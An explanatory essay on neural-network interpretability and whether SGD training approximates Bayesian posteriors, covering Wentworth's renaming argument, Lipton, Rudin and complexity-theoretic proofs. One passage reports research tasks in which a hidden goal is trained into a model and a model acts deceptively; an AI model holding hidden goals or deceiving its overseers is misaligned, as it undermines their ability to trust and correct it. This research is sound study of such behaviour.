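# Whether neural networks can be usefully interpreted, and whether they approximate Bayesian posteriors

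## Two claims about neural networks, and the terms they use

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and generate text. People often call them black boxes because no programmer chose the numbers, so nobody can tell at a glance what any of them is for.

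Two claims challenge that reputation. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argued on the Alignment Forum that neural networks are no less interpretable than models built from logic, probability or diagrams of cause and effect. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained in the ordinary way with an estimate of what randomly chosen networks would do if they happened to fit the same data. It concluded that training behaves, to a first approximation, like sampling from a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to competing hypotheses once the evidence is in. This idea is attractive because Bayesian reasoning favours simple explanations, given a suitable starting point, and its forecasts come true about as often as their stated confidence implies.

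Neither claim implies the other. A system could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still consist of a trillion numbers that no one can interpret.

### Weights, activations and training

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a stack of layers made of simple units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.25, the total is 0.75. A common non-linear function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit passes on 0.75, which is called its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes activations as the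 long lists of numbers between the input and output words, and notes that people cannot easily decode them. Much interpretability research involves searching these lists for features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a tree in a photograph, that the network uses or represents internally.

Training begins with random weights. The training program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Computing the slope over a large dataset is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates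 it at each step from a small random batch of examples. SGD and its variants are the usual way to train a neural network.

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have far more weights than they need to fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues take their starting puzzle from an earlier experiment in which networks learned random labels for a standard collection of photographs, with only moderately more computation than the correct labels required. A network that can memorise random labels can fit the training data in an enormous number of ways. For a task with two possible labels and 100 unseen test images, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>, ways to label the test images, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training data perfectly. Nearly all of these labellings are useless, yet training on correct labels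 tends to lead to one that is mostly right. Something must favour good solutions, and researchers call this preference an inductive bias, or a simplicity bias where it favours simple functions. The second claim is a proposed explanation of where this bias comes from.

### What "interpretable" can mean

"Interpretability" has no agreed technical meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used the word for different and sometimes conflicting things. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

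Lipton calls the strictest form of transparency simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. People can disagree about how much time is reasonable, and about whether to measure the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, might have 1,024 end points but need only ten questions for any one case. Someone could easily follow a single prediction without understanding the whole tree.

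A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A decomposable model may be far too big to hold in mind, but a person can say what any part of it is for. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the trained model. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, and Lipton noted that deep learning had no such guarantee.

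Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, images highlighting the pixels that most influenced the output, and lists of similar past cases. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this way, since people explain their decisions without access to the workings of their brains. Such explanations can inform or mislead. In one system Lipton describes, one model chose actions while a second learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. The explanations could sound plausible even if they did not match what drove the first model's choices.

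Interpretability, in the broad sense that most of the evidence bears on, is how far a person can work out what a model's parts stand for and why it gives its outputs. Whether a claim about interpretability holds depends heavily on which narrower meaning it uses. A transparent model is one that people are meant to understand by reading it directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few inputs. If the standard is simulatability, a diagram with five variables is clearly more interpretable than a network with a billion weights. Wentworth's meaning is closer to decomposability. He argues that interpreting a model means matching its internal parts to things in the world, and that simpler models look easier to interpret because people have already labeled their parts. Lipton also doubted that linear models are always more interpretable.

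An interpretation that gives part of a network a meaning is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do, find a fault in it, detect an aim that isn't apparent from its outputs, or change its behaviour better than they could without it. Lipton describes a well-known fault in a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away from them.

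Lipton asked researchers who offer post-hoc explanations to name an objective and show that the explanation meets it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, makes a similar demand and proposes tasks with checkable answers. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to extract it. In another, researchers predict a minimal change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, and then test it. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated tools only when those fail. This is sensible because researchers don't need an elaborate map of a model's internals to discover a hidden goal they can find by asking the model.

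An explanation can be useful in this sense without being complete. The Google DeepMind team credits its field's practical successes to understanding that was useful but highly incomplete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's interpretability researchers from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

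### Priors, posteriors and predictions

Bayes' rule starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior. *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) teaches the rule with a drawer of coins, and a version with two kinds of coin is enough to show every step.

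Suppose a drawer holds four fair coins and one bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Someone takes a coin at random, cannot tell which kind it is, and tosses it three times. It lands heads every time.

The prior is 0.8 for "fair" and 0.2 for "bent". The likelihood of three heads is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for a fair coin and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for the bent one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 and 0.1458, which add up to 0.2458. Dividing each product by that total gives a posterior of 0.407 for "fair" and 0.593 for "bent", so the coin is now more likely to be bent than fair.

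The posterior predictive for the next toss is the average of the two hypotheses' forecasts, 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.407 × 0.5 + 0.593 × 0.9 = 0.737. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in the companion notes *Bayesian Updating*, warn students to distinguish posterior probabilities, which are for hypotheses, from posterior predictive probabilities, which are for future data.

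| Heads seen so far | Probability that the coin is fair | Probability that the coin is bent | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.593 | 0.737 |

Instead of averaging, a forecaster who has seen three heads could pick one kind of coin at random, using the posterior probabilities, and predict as if the coin were certainly of that kind. The forecast would be 0.9 about 59% of the time and 0.5 about 41% of the time, but never the average, 0.737. The random pick carries no extra information about the real coin, so over many repetitions a fourth head follows three heads 73.7% of the time whichever number the forecaster announces. The forecasts of 0.9 are therefore too high and the forecasts of 0.5 too low, even though the forecaster drew from the right posterior. Only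 the average is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

This matters for neural networks because a trained network is a single setting of the weights. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) considers a method Bayesian if it averages over all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. Picking the one setting with the highest posterior probability uses a prior and Bayes' rule, but Wilson calls it "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on a single hypothesis.

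The difference shrinks when the data strongly favor one hypothesis. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin's probability falls to 0.011, and the averaged forecast is 0.896, almost the same as the 0.9 forecast from the bent coin alone. Wilson argues that the data usually don't settle the matter for neural networks, because many settings of the weights fit the data well but give different predictions for new inputs. He considers ignoring this uncertainty a key reason why single networks tend to be overconfident. A rough remedy is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs.

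A single trained network may therefore get only some of the hoped-for benefits of a Bayesian posterior. If training draws from a posterior that favours simple functions, the network will usually be simple too, since most draws land where most of the probability is. It does not inherit well-calibrated uncertainty in the same way, because that comes from averaging predictions over the whole posterior.

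### What "Bayesian" can mean

Mingard and colleagues apply the word to training, which might be called the sampling sense. Their hypotheses are functions, and they identify a function by the labels that a network gives to a fixed set of inputs. Many different settings of the weights produce the same function. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, so it reflects how much of the space of possible weights f takes up and has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. The likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every example in the training set S right, and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

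P<sub>B</sub>(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data.

Guess and check would produce the same distribution. This procedure draws random weights repeatedly, discards every network that makes a mistake on the training data, and counts the functions that remain. If a million draws left 1,000 networks and 600 of them computed f, the estimated posterior probability of f would be 0.6. The other quantity, P<sub>SGD</sub>(f|S), is the probability that an ordinary training run ends at f. The claim is that the two are roughly equal, so about 600 in every 1,000 training runs would also end at f. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a plain-language summary of the research, concludes that networks generalise well mainly because of the prior, and that SGD's own biases make a much smaller difference. It adds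 that SGD may matter more for some kinds of network that the group had not tested extensively.

"Bayesian" is also used in a label-probability sense, in which a network is Bayesian if it outputs the probability of a label given the input. Arbel and colleagues define the Bayes optimal predictor as the function with the lowest average loss over the whole population that the data come from, not just the training sample. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, that function outputs true frequencies. For example, if 30% of patients with identical scans have a tumour, it outputs 0.3. The definition involves no prior over weights and no updating. How close a real network comes to this predictor depends on how much data it has and how well training goes.

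The in-context sense applies to language models, which can adapt to examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model is Bayesian in this sense if its predictions change as Bayes' rule requires while it reads the prompt. The coin example could be used as a test. If the prompt describes the drawer and reports two heads, the model should assign a probability of 0.679 to heads on the next toss, and after a third head it should assign 0.737.

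The senses are easy to confuse, partly because they sometimes coincide. Suppose a network learns to predict the next toss from millions of sequences, each produced by a coin from such a drawer. After three heads, a fourth follows with frequency 0.737, so that output has the lowest average loss. On this task, a network that succeeds in the label-probability sense therefore also succeeds in the in-context sense. But the prior here is the four-to-one mix of coins behind the training data, not the distribution of random weights. The network's success is not evidence about whether SGD finds functions as often as guess and check would, because a quite different training method could have arrived at the same network.

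The reverse inference also fails, because SGD could sample functions exactly as guess and check does while each resulting network put 99% confidence on answers that were right 80% of the time. In general, evidence for one sense is not evidence for the others. Testing the sampling sense requires training many times and counting the functions reached. Testing the label-probability sense requires comparing outputs with real frequencies, and testing the in-context sense requires prompts for which someone can work out the Bayesian answer in advance.

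## The argument that simple models only look readable because of their labels

John Wentworth begins his argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a diagram that almost anyone can follow. It is in the style of Judea Pearl, whose work made such diagrams a standard tool for reasoning about cause and effect. Arrows run from "season" to "rain" and "sprinkler", because some seasons are wetter and people water their lawns more in summer. Arrows also run from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet pavement", and from "wet pavement" to "slippery pavement".

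The diagram is shorthand for a calculation. A program can find the probability of any combination of events by multiplying five simpler probabilities:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

With four seasons, and every other variable either true or false, this takes 17 numbers. Without the arrows, listing the probability of every combination would take 63. The program can use the 17 numbers to work out how likely it is that it rained if the pavement is wet, or how often the pavement would be wet if someone removed the sprinkler.

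Wentworth then replaces the five names with random strings. The calculations give the same results, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about. The same code could describe a different system, in which the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, both affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. He concludes that the diagram looked clear because of the names, which play no part in the mathematics.

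The rest of the argument depends on Wentworth's view that interpreting a model means matching its parts to things in the world. By that standard, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees has succeeded. The equivalent task for the diagram is to remove the names and work out what each node represents. Wentworth considers this basically the same problem and says people are no better at solving it for diagrams than for networks. Labeling a node "tree" does not show that it tracks trees. He even sees an advantage in networks, because their parts have no names that could give people a false sense of understanding.

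His definition misses a distinction drawn by Ash Gray, a commenter on the post, between how a model's parts combine to produce an output and what the parts refer to, which philosophers call grounding. A reader can still learn much about how the parts combine from the renamed diagram. If "wet pavement" is renamed G4 and "slippery pavement" is renamed G5, the arrows still show that G5 depends on the other nodes only through G4, so anyone who knows the value of G4 can ignore the rest when predicting G5. A reader can't get that kind of information from a list of a billion weights.

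Two tasks of the same kind can also differ in difficulty, just as counting the coins in a purse is easier than counting the coins in a bank vault. A person with a year of daily values for the five nodes and access to weather records could probably recover most of the names in an afternoon.

### Wishful names in early AI programs

The renaming test is much older than the networks Wentworth had in mind. Computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed it in 1976 in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a paper about bad habits in AI research that he admitted sharing. Ireson-Paine's summary for programmers describes one of these habits as naming parts of a program after what the programmer would like them to do instead of what they do. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics.

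*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's best-known example. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that the program understands, which is what the researcher needs to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

He also attacked semantic networks, webs of named concepts joined by links such as "is a". In *Truly Part of You*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, discusses a program that represents happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Neither node has anything inside it. If the second is renamed G1073, the program no longer seems to contain any knowledge about happiness. Yudkowsky then randomises every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and writes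 that the English names "don't grow back" once deleted. Nobody could tell from what remains whether the programmer had meant happiness or hamburgers.

Some names, however, can be recovered from what the code does. A sorting routine called G0034 still puts lists in order, and anyone who runs it a few times can name it correctly. The result of McDermott's test therefore depends on how much of the meaning of a program's parts is apparent from what they do. The test supports Wentworth's warning about names, but it doesn't establish that diagrams and networks are equally hard to interpret.

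The warning also applies to people who study networks. A researcher might label a neuron a tree detector when it actually responds to green textures or to a patch of sky above something dark. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the tests researchers use to compare AI systems. A high score on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name may reflect only a narrow version of that skill.

### Linear models with many inputs

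Lipton, writing about linear models, reached a conclusion close to Wentworth's by a different argument. These models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Their inputs usually have good names, but Lipton is concerned that people can still misread the weights.

Lipton argues that a linear model with a very large number of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. An early version of his argument, KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), also points out that when inputs are highly correlated, one may matter only when another is absent, and an input that ought to raise the prediction can have a negative weight.

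Suppose two thermometers hang side by side on a wall, and a model uses their readings, a and b, to predict the temperature at a nearby desk. One training run produces the formula a, which ignores the second thermometer. Another produces 5a − 4b. The two predictions differ by 4(a − b), which is close to zero whenever the thermometers agree.

| Reading a | Reading b | Prediction from a | Prediction from 5a − 4b |
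|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| 22.0 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| 20.0 | 0.0 (broken) | 20.0 | 100.0 |

On ordinary days the two formulas fit the data almost equally well, as would any pair of weights that add up to 1. Yet someone who read the weights as facts about the room would conclude from the first formula that b is irrelevant, and from the second that a higher reading on b means a colder desk. A common remedy is to penalise large weights during training. This would push the model towards half of a plus half of b, but the preference for those weights would come from the penalty rather than the data.

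The choice of inputs can also reverse a weight's sign. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the inputs also indicate who is old, very young or has a weak immune system. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk. Of 1,000 elderly people, 900 are vaccinated, and 10% of those catch flu, compared with 20% of the other 100. Of 1,000 younger people, only 100 are vaccinated, and 1% of those catch flu, compared with 2% of the rest. In total, 91 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, but only 38 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people do. A model without age as an input will give vaccination a positive weight, even though the vaccine lowers everyone's risk.

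Lipton's last complaint is that developers of linear models often have to feed them elaborate combinations of the raw measurements to match a deep network on a hard task. The weight on such a combination may be easy to read while the combination itself means little. A deep network can often take the raw measurements directly, so at least its inputs are easy to understand.

These are good reasons not to treat weights as discoveries about the world, but weaker reasons to think that a linear model and a network are equally opaque. The weights in 5a − 4b show exactly what the formula does, so anyone can see that a broken second thermometer will ruin the prediction. A network trained on the same two readings could have the same fault, but it would be harder to find.

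### Size and structure

The comments on Wentworth's post give better evidence about where the two kinds of model differ. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Wentworth's point was true and important but his title was too strong. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled numbers to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the probabilistic model may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody can interpret either one. Byrnes suggested a more modest claim, that systems built from logic or probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

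Another commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller than N. In their view, a much smaller model is enough only when people already understand the process well enough to rule out most possibilities, as in many physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that there is nothing more for a bigger model to capture.

A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, objected that Wentworth had ignored real alternatives. Other researchers had trained decision trees to imitate more opaque models, and a system called Deep3, which produced readable programs, had matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. These examples show that a readable substitute sometimes exists. Another participant replied that a tree large enough to imitate GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not be very interpretable either. A person could trace any single decision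 back through the tree, but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in a new situation or in reasoning where each of many steps builds on the last. The first researcher did not know whether the methods would scale.

Structure can matter even when the number of parts is the same. Alex Khripin described training a model to approximate a physical system. With a linear model, it was trivial to guarantee that predictions would change smoothly, and always in the same direction, where there were no data. Guaranteeing the same for a sufficiently complex network took considerable effort. Khripin therefore knew something useful about how the linear model would behave in untested conditions, without relying on the name of any internal part.

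Khripin also imagined a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. The detector is unreliable, but anyone who reads its code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that he would call this detector uninterpretable, because it is wrong to interpret it as a tree detector. He is right about the name, but the example counts against his broader claim. If someone deletes the word "tree", a reader can still see that the code looks for green pixels, and can work out from that both the correct name and the likely failures.

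Another objection is that researchers who study a network have to discover how it calculates, as well as what its parts stand for. One commenter argued that if researchers found that a network was performing Bayesian inference on an enormous diagram, this would be huge progress, even if they didn't understand most of the diagram. The commenter's reason was that anyone who builds the diagram directly already knows that each table holds probabilities and that a standard procedure combines them, and only has to discover what the nodes stand for. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it. He answered that a network and a diagram are both circuits, in which each part interacts directly with only certain others. He sees basically the same structure in both when he compares the circuits alone, without the inference procedure that runs on the diagram.

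Models can still differ a good deal in how tangled they are. According to OpenAI's *Understanding Neural Networks Through Sparse Circuits*, each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. Researchers therefore have to find the meaningful parts before they can name them. OpenAI trained networks in which each neuron had only a few dozen connections. For simple behaviours, these networks contained small, understandable circuits that were sufficient to produce the behaviour. This is evidence that a neural network's structure affects how interpretable it is. However, useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient.

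### Programs written by hand and models learned from data

Some very large models of the world are readable. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gave as examples the Unity game engine, which simulates physical scenes; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one understands all of RenderMan, but a programmer can open the part that handles reflections and work out what it does.

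Wentworth replied that large programs have a version of the same problem. Variables drift from what their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs. He agreed that the problem is much worse in an automatically generated system of the same size. This is a substantial concession, because it means names are more reliable when the people who write them also design the parts.

People cannot write by hand all the knowledge that a broadly knowledgeable system needs. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) considers what it would take to put everyday facts directly into a program. For example, tyres are usually black, but some are other colours, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. Byrnes argues that source code containing all such facts would be so long and complicated that nobody could understand it. RenderMan avoids this problem because the physics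 of light is compact and people had already worked it out.

Several participants concluded that learning, not the network form, makes a model opaque. An engineer could design a small network by hand, choosing what each neuron represents and setting the weights to match, and it would be easy to interpret. Causal diagrams seem clear because people usually draw them by hand. Wentworth accepts this premise and uses it in his own defence. He argues that hand-drawn diagrams cannot do what trained networks do, so a fair comparison has to be with diagrams learned from data.

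Causal diagrams are harder to read when a computer has to learn them. *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) notes that at the start of training nobody knows the correct layout of a causal graph or the functions that connect its nodes, so a computer has to learn both. If the learning procedure adds nodes to explain the data, those nodes have no names, just as neurons have none. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, attributes the difficulty to the subject matter. Researchers have fully worked out how some small networks solve simple problems, which suggests that networks are hard to read because of what they have learned about, not because they are made of matrices. On this view, any model that captured the same complicated subject would be similarly hard to read.

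In *A New Approach to Interpretability*, Leonhart (2026) tries to avoid the problem of names. Leonhart's programming language, Sutra, turns a program into a trainable network. In a proof of concept, Leonhart wrote the trained numbers back into the program, and the new program reproduced the network's behaviour almost exactly. Anyone can check this without knowing what the variables mean. But a network's weights already describe its behaviour exactly, so an equivalent program is an improvement only if people can reason about it more easily, and exact agreement does not establish that.

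Wentworth ended up with a narrower claim than the one in his title. Another commenter pointed out that a team can design each part to do a job that people understand or train the whole system at once, and that the first approach should remain manageable as systems get larger. Wentworth agreed that a probabilistic model would be more interpretable for the same system, but maintained that the central problem, working out how internal parts correspond to the world, is basically the same for both. The commenter agreed that the difference is mostly one of degree if the probabilistic model is learned, and did not know whether it was large enough to matter.

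### Rudin's case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, believes the difference is often large and that developers should take advantage of it. She argued this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She is concerned with decisions about matters such as parole, medical treatment and loans, where a hidden mistake can do serious harm.

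Rudin objects to building an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model's predictions always matched the first's, nobody would need the first. If they match 90% of the time, the second model's explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

Rudin also denies that transparent models have to be less accurate. Her main example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and which can use more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS learned three rules from criminal records in Florida. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for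 everyone else. Rudin reports that they were about as accurate as COMPAS.

She expects this to be common with structured data, meaning tables whose columns record meaningful facts such as age. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The thermometer weights were uninformative because many sets of weights fit equally well. Here too, a reader can't treat any one model as the truth about the world, but a developer can choose one that people can read. A readable model may even end up more accurate, because the developer can see where it goes wrong and correct the data.

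Rudin acknowledges that this is difficult. Finding the best short list of rules can be a very hard computation, and deciding what counts as readable takes knowledge of the field. She does not reject neural networks, and her group built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, so that a person can see which comparisons led to the answer. It was about as accurate as comparable networks without this feature.

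The rule list is a strong counterexample to the idea that all models doing the same job are equally hard to interpret. A computer learned it from data, so learning alone does not make a model opaque. It also has no hidden parts to name. Its inputs are columns in a criminal record, so if someone renamed "age" as G1073, a clerk could still identify it by comparing a few entries with dates of birth. A court that replaced the list with a large network of the same accuracy would have a model that is harder to interpret.

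Labels can still mislead the court. The list predicts arrests, so a judge who reads its output as "risk of committing a crime" is mislabelling it. People can commit crimes without being caught, and police may arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. The rules are short enough for the judge to notice the mistake, but only if the judge checks what they predict.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from problems like this one, with meaningful inputs and outcomes that nobody can predict very well. Wentworth's commenters expected a small model to be enough in roughly these conditions. No one has found a short list of rules that can translate a novel or write software, and the bird network shows only that developers can make part of an image classifier's reasoning visible. Wentworth's comparison between two enormous, unlabelled systems is more relevant to models that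 work with raw text.

### What the argument leaves to measurement

Wentworth and McDermott are right that a label is not evidence. It records what somebody believed or hoped when they named the node, so researchers have to check it against the node's behaviour, in both causal diagrams and neural networks. Thought experiments about renaming nodes cannot show how long that check would take, or how much a simpler structure would shorten it.

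One commenter guessed that if making large models safe enough for critical decisions required closing a gap of 1,000 units, converting a network into a slightly smaller diagram with correct labels on every node might close between 1 and 5 of them. The gain would be much greater for a three-rule list. Researchers could replace this guess with a measurement by taking two equally accurate models, removing the names from their internal parts, and comparing how quickly people recover the meanings and how well they then predict each model's mistakes. Proofs about how the work of explaining a model grows with its size can also supply part of the answer.

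## Proofs about how hard different models are to explain

To compare models by proof, researchers need a definition of interpretability that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proposed one in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They choose a question about a single prediction, such as which facts about the case were enough to decide it, and work out how fast the computing time needed to answer it grows with the model's size. This calculation doesn't use the labels that Wentworth distrusted. If the time grows much faster for neural networks than for decision trees, trees count as more interpretable for that question.

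The rate of growth matters because it determines whether a computation is feasible for large models. Suppose a program has to try every combination of a model's yes-or-no inputs, at a billion combinations per second. This takes about a second with 30 inputs and about 37 years with 60. If the time grew with the square of the number of inputs instead, 60 inputs would take only four times as long as 30.

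Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by this kind of growth. The results below use five:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes", as it can check a completed Sudoku.
- coNP contains the problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "no".
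- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if programs could get instant answers to any NP problem.
- #P contains problems of counting how many solutions there are, where each solution is quick to check.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, but this depends on P and NP being different. The comparisons between models therefore remain conditional on that too. Nobody had publicly settled the question as of 28 November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related conjecture about algebraic formulas, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a long-recognised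 warm-up for P versus NP.

### Three questions about one prediction

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. An author might want to know the smallest change to the paper that would reverse the decision, or the smallest set of facts about the paper that forced the decision, whatever the rest was like. The author might also ask how many of the possible papers that share certain facts the program would accept. These possible papers are completions, meaning all the ways of filling in the inputs that are still open.

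Suppose a linear classifier uses three inputs to decide whether to accept a paper. It gives the paper 5 points for citing the journal, 3 points for being under ten pages and −2 points for having many formulas. It then subtracts 4 and accepts the paper if the total is at least zero. A short paper that cites the journal and has few formulas scores 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, so the classifier accepts it.

To find the smallest set of facts that forced this decision, rank the facts by how much each one helped. The citation was worth 5 points, the length 3 and the lack of formulas 2, since many formulas would have cost that much. Then keep only the top fact and make everything else as unfavourable as possible. A long paper with a citation and many formulas scores 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, so the citation alone was not enough. No other single fact can be enough either, because each was worth less. With the citation and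 the length fixed, the worst possible score is 5 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 2. Two facts therefore forced the decision. (The citation and the lack of formulas would also have been enough, with a worst score of 1.)

The same ranking gives the smallest change that reverses the decision. Without the citation the paper scores −1, so one change is enough. For the count, we fix only the citation and leave the other two inputs open, and three of the four completions score at least zero.

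This method is fast because each input moves the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are. With 60 inputs, a program could sort them and test the top one, the top two and so on, without trying every subset. An editor could still explain very little if each input were the brightness of a single pixel. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement, and they don't present theirs as definitive.

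### Why networks are harder

In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so there may be no such ranking. The proofs use this flexibility. For example, a unit can add up its n inputs and subtract n − 1. It then outputs 1 only if every input is 1, so it computes a logical AND. Another simple unit computes NOT. Barceló and colleagues show that a network built from such units can reproduce any logical circuit, and so can encode many kinds of puzzle.

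For example, each input could stand for a guard post at a junction in a museum, and the network could output "yes" if every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. If there are no guards at first, the smallest change that reverses the output is to add the fewest guards who can cover every corridor. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A fast way to find the smallest change for any network would therefore be a fast way to solve vertex cover and every other problem in NP.

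The results cover neural networks, linear classifiers and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by letting separate branches rejoin. They also cover the simpler task of checking whether a given set of facts is enough to determine the output.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
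| What is the smallest set of inputs that forces it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs force it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are harder to explain than linear classifiers and decision diagrams in every comparison except counting completions, which is equally hard for networks and linear classifiers. Even there, a program can quickly approximate the count for a linear classifier, but not for networks in general. Finding the smallest set that forces the output is easier for linear classifiers than for decision diagrams, while counting completions is easier for decision diagrams.

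This is evidence against the claim in Wentworth's title, at least for models of equal size. Part of the result was guaranteed, because a linear classifier is a network without hidden layers, and a network can copy a decision diagram without becoming much larger. Networks as a class therefore could not have been easier to explain on any question. The informative part is that they were strictly harder on most questions.

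Depth also matters, but the classes in the table are too coarse to show it because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their proof covers networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it relies on a further unproven assumption about complexity classes.

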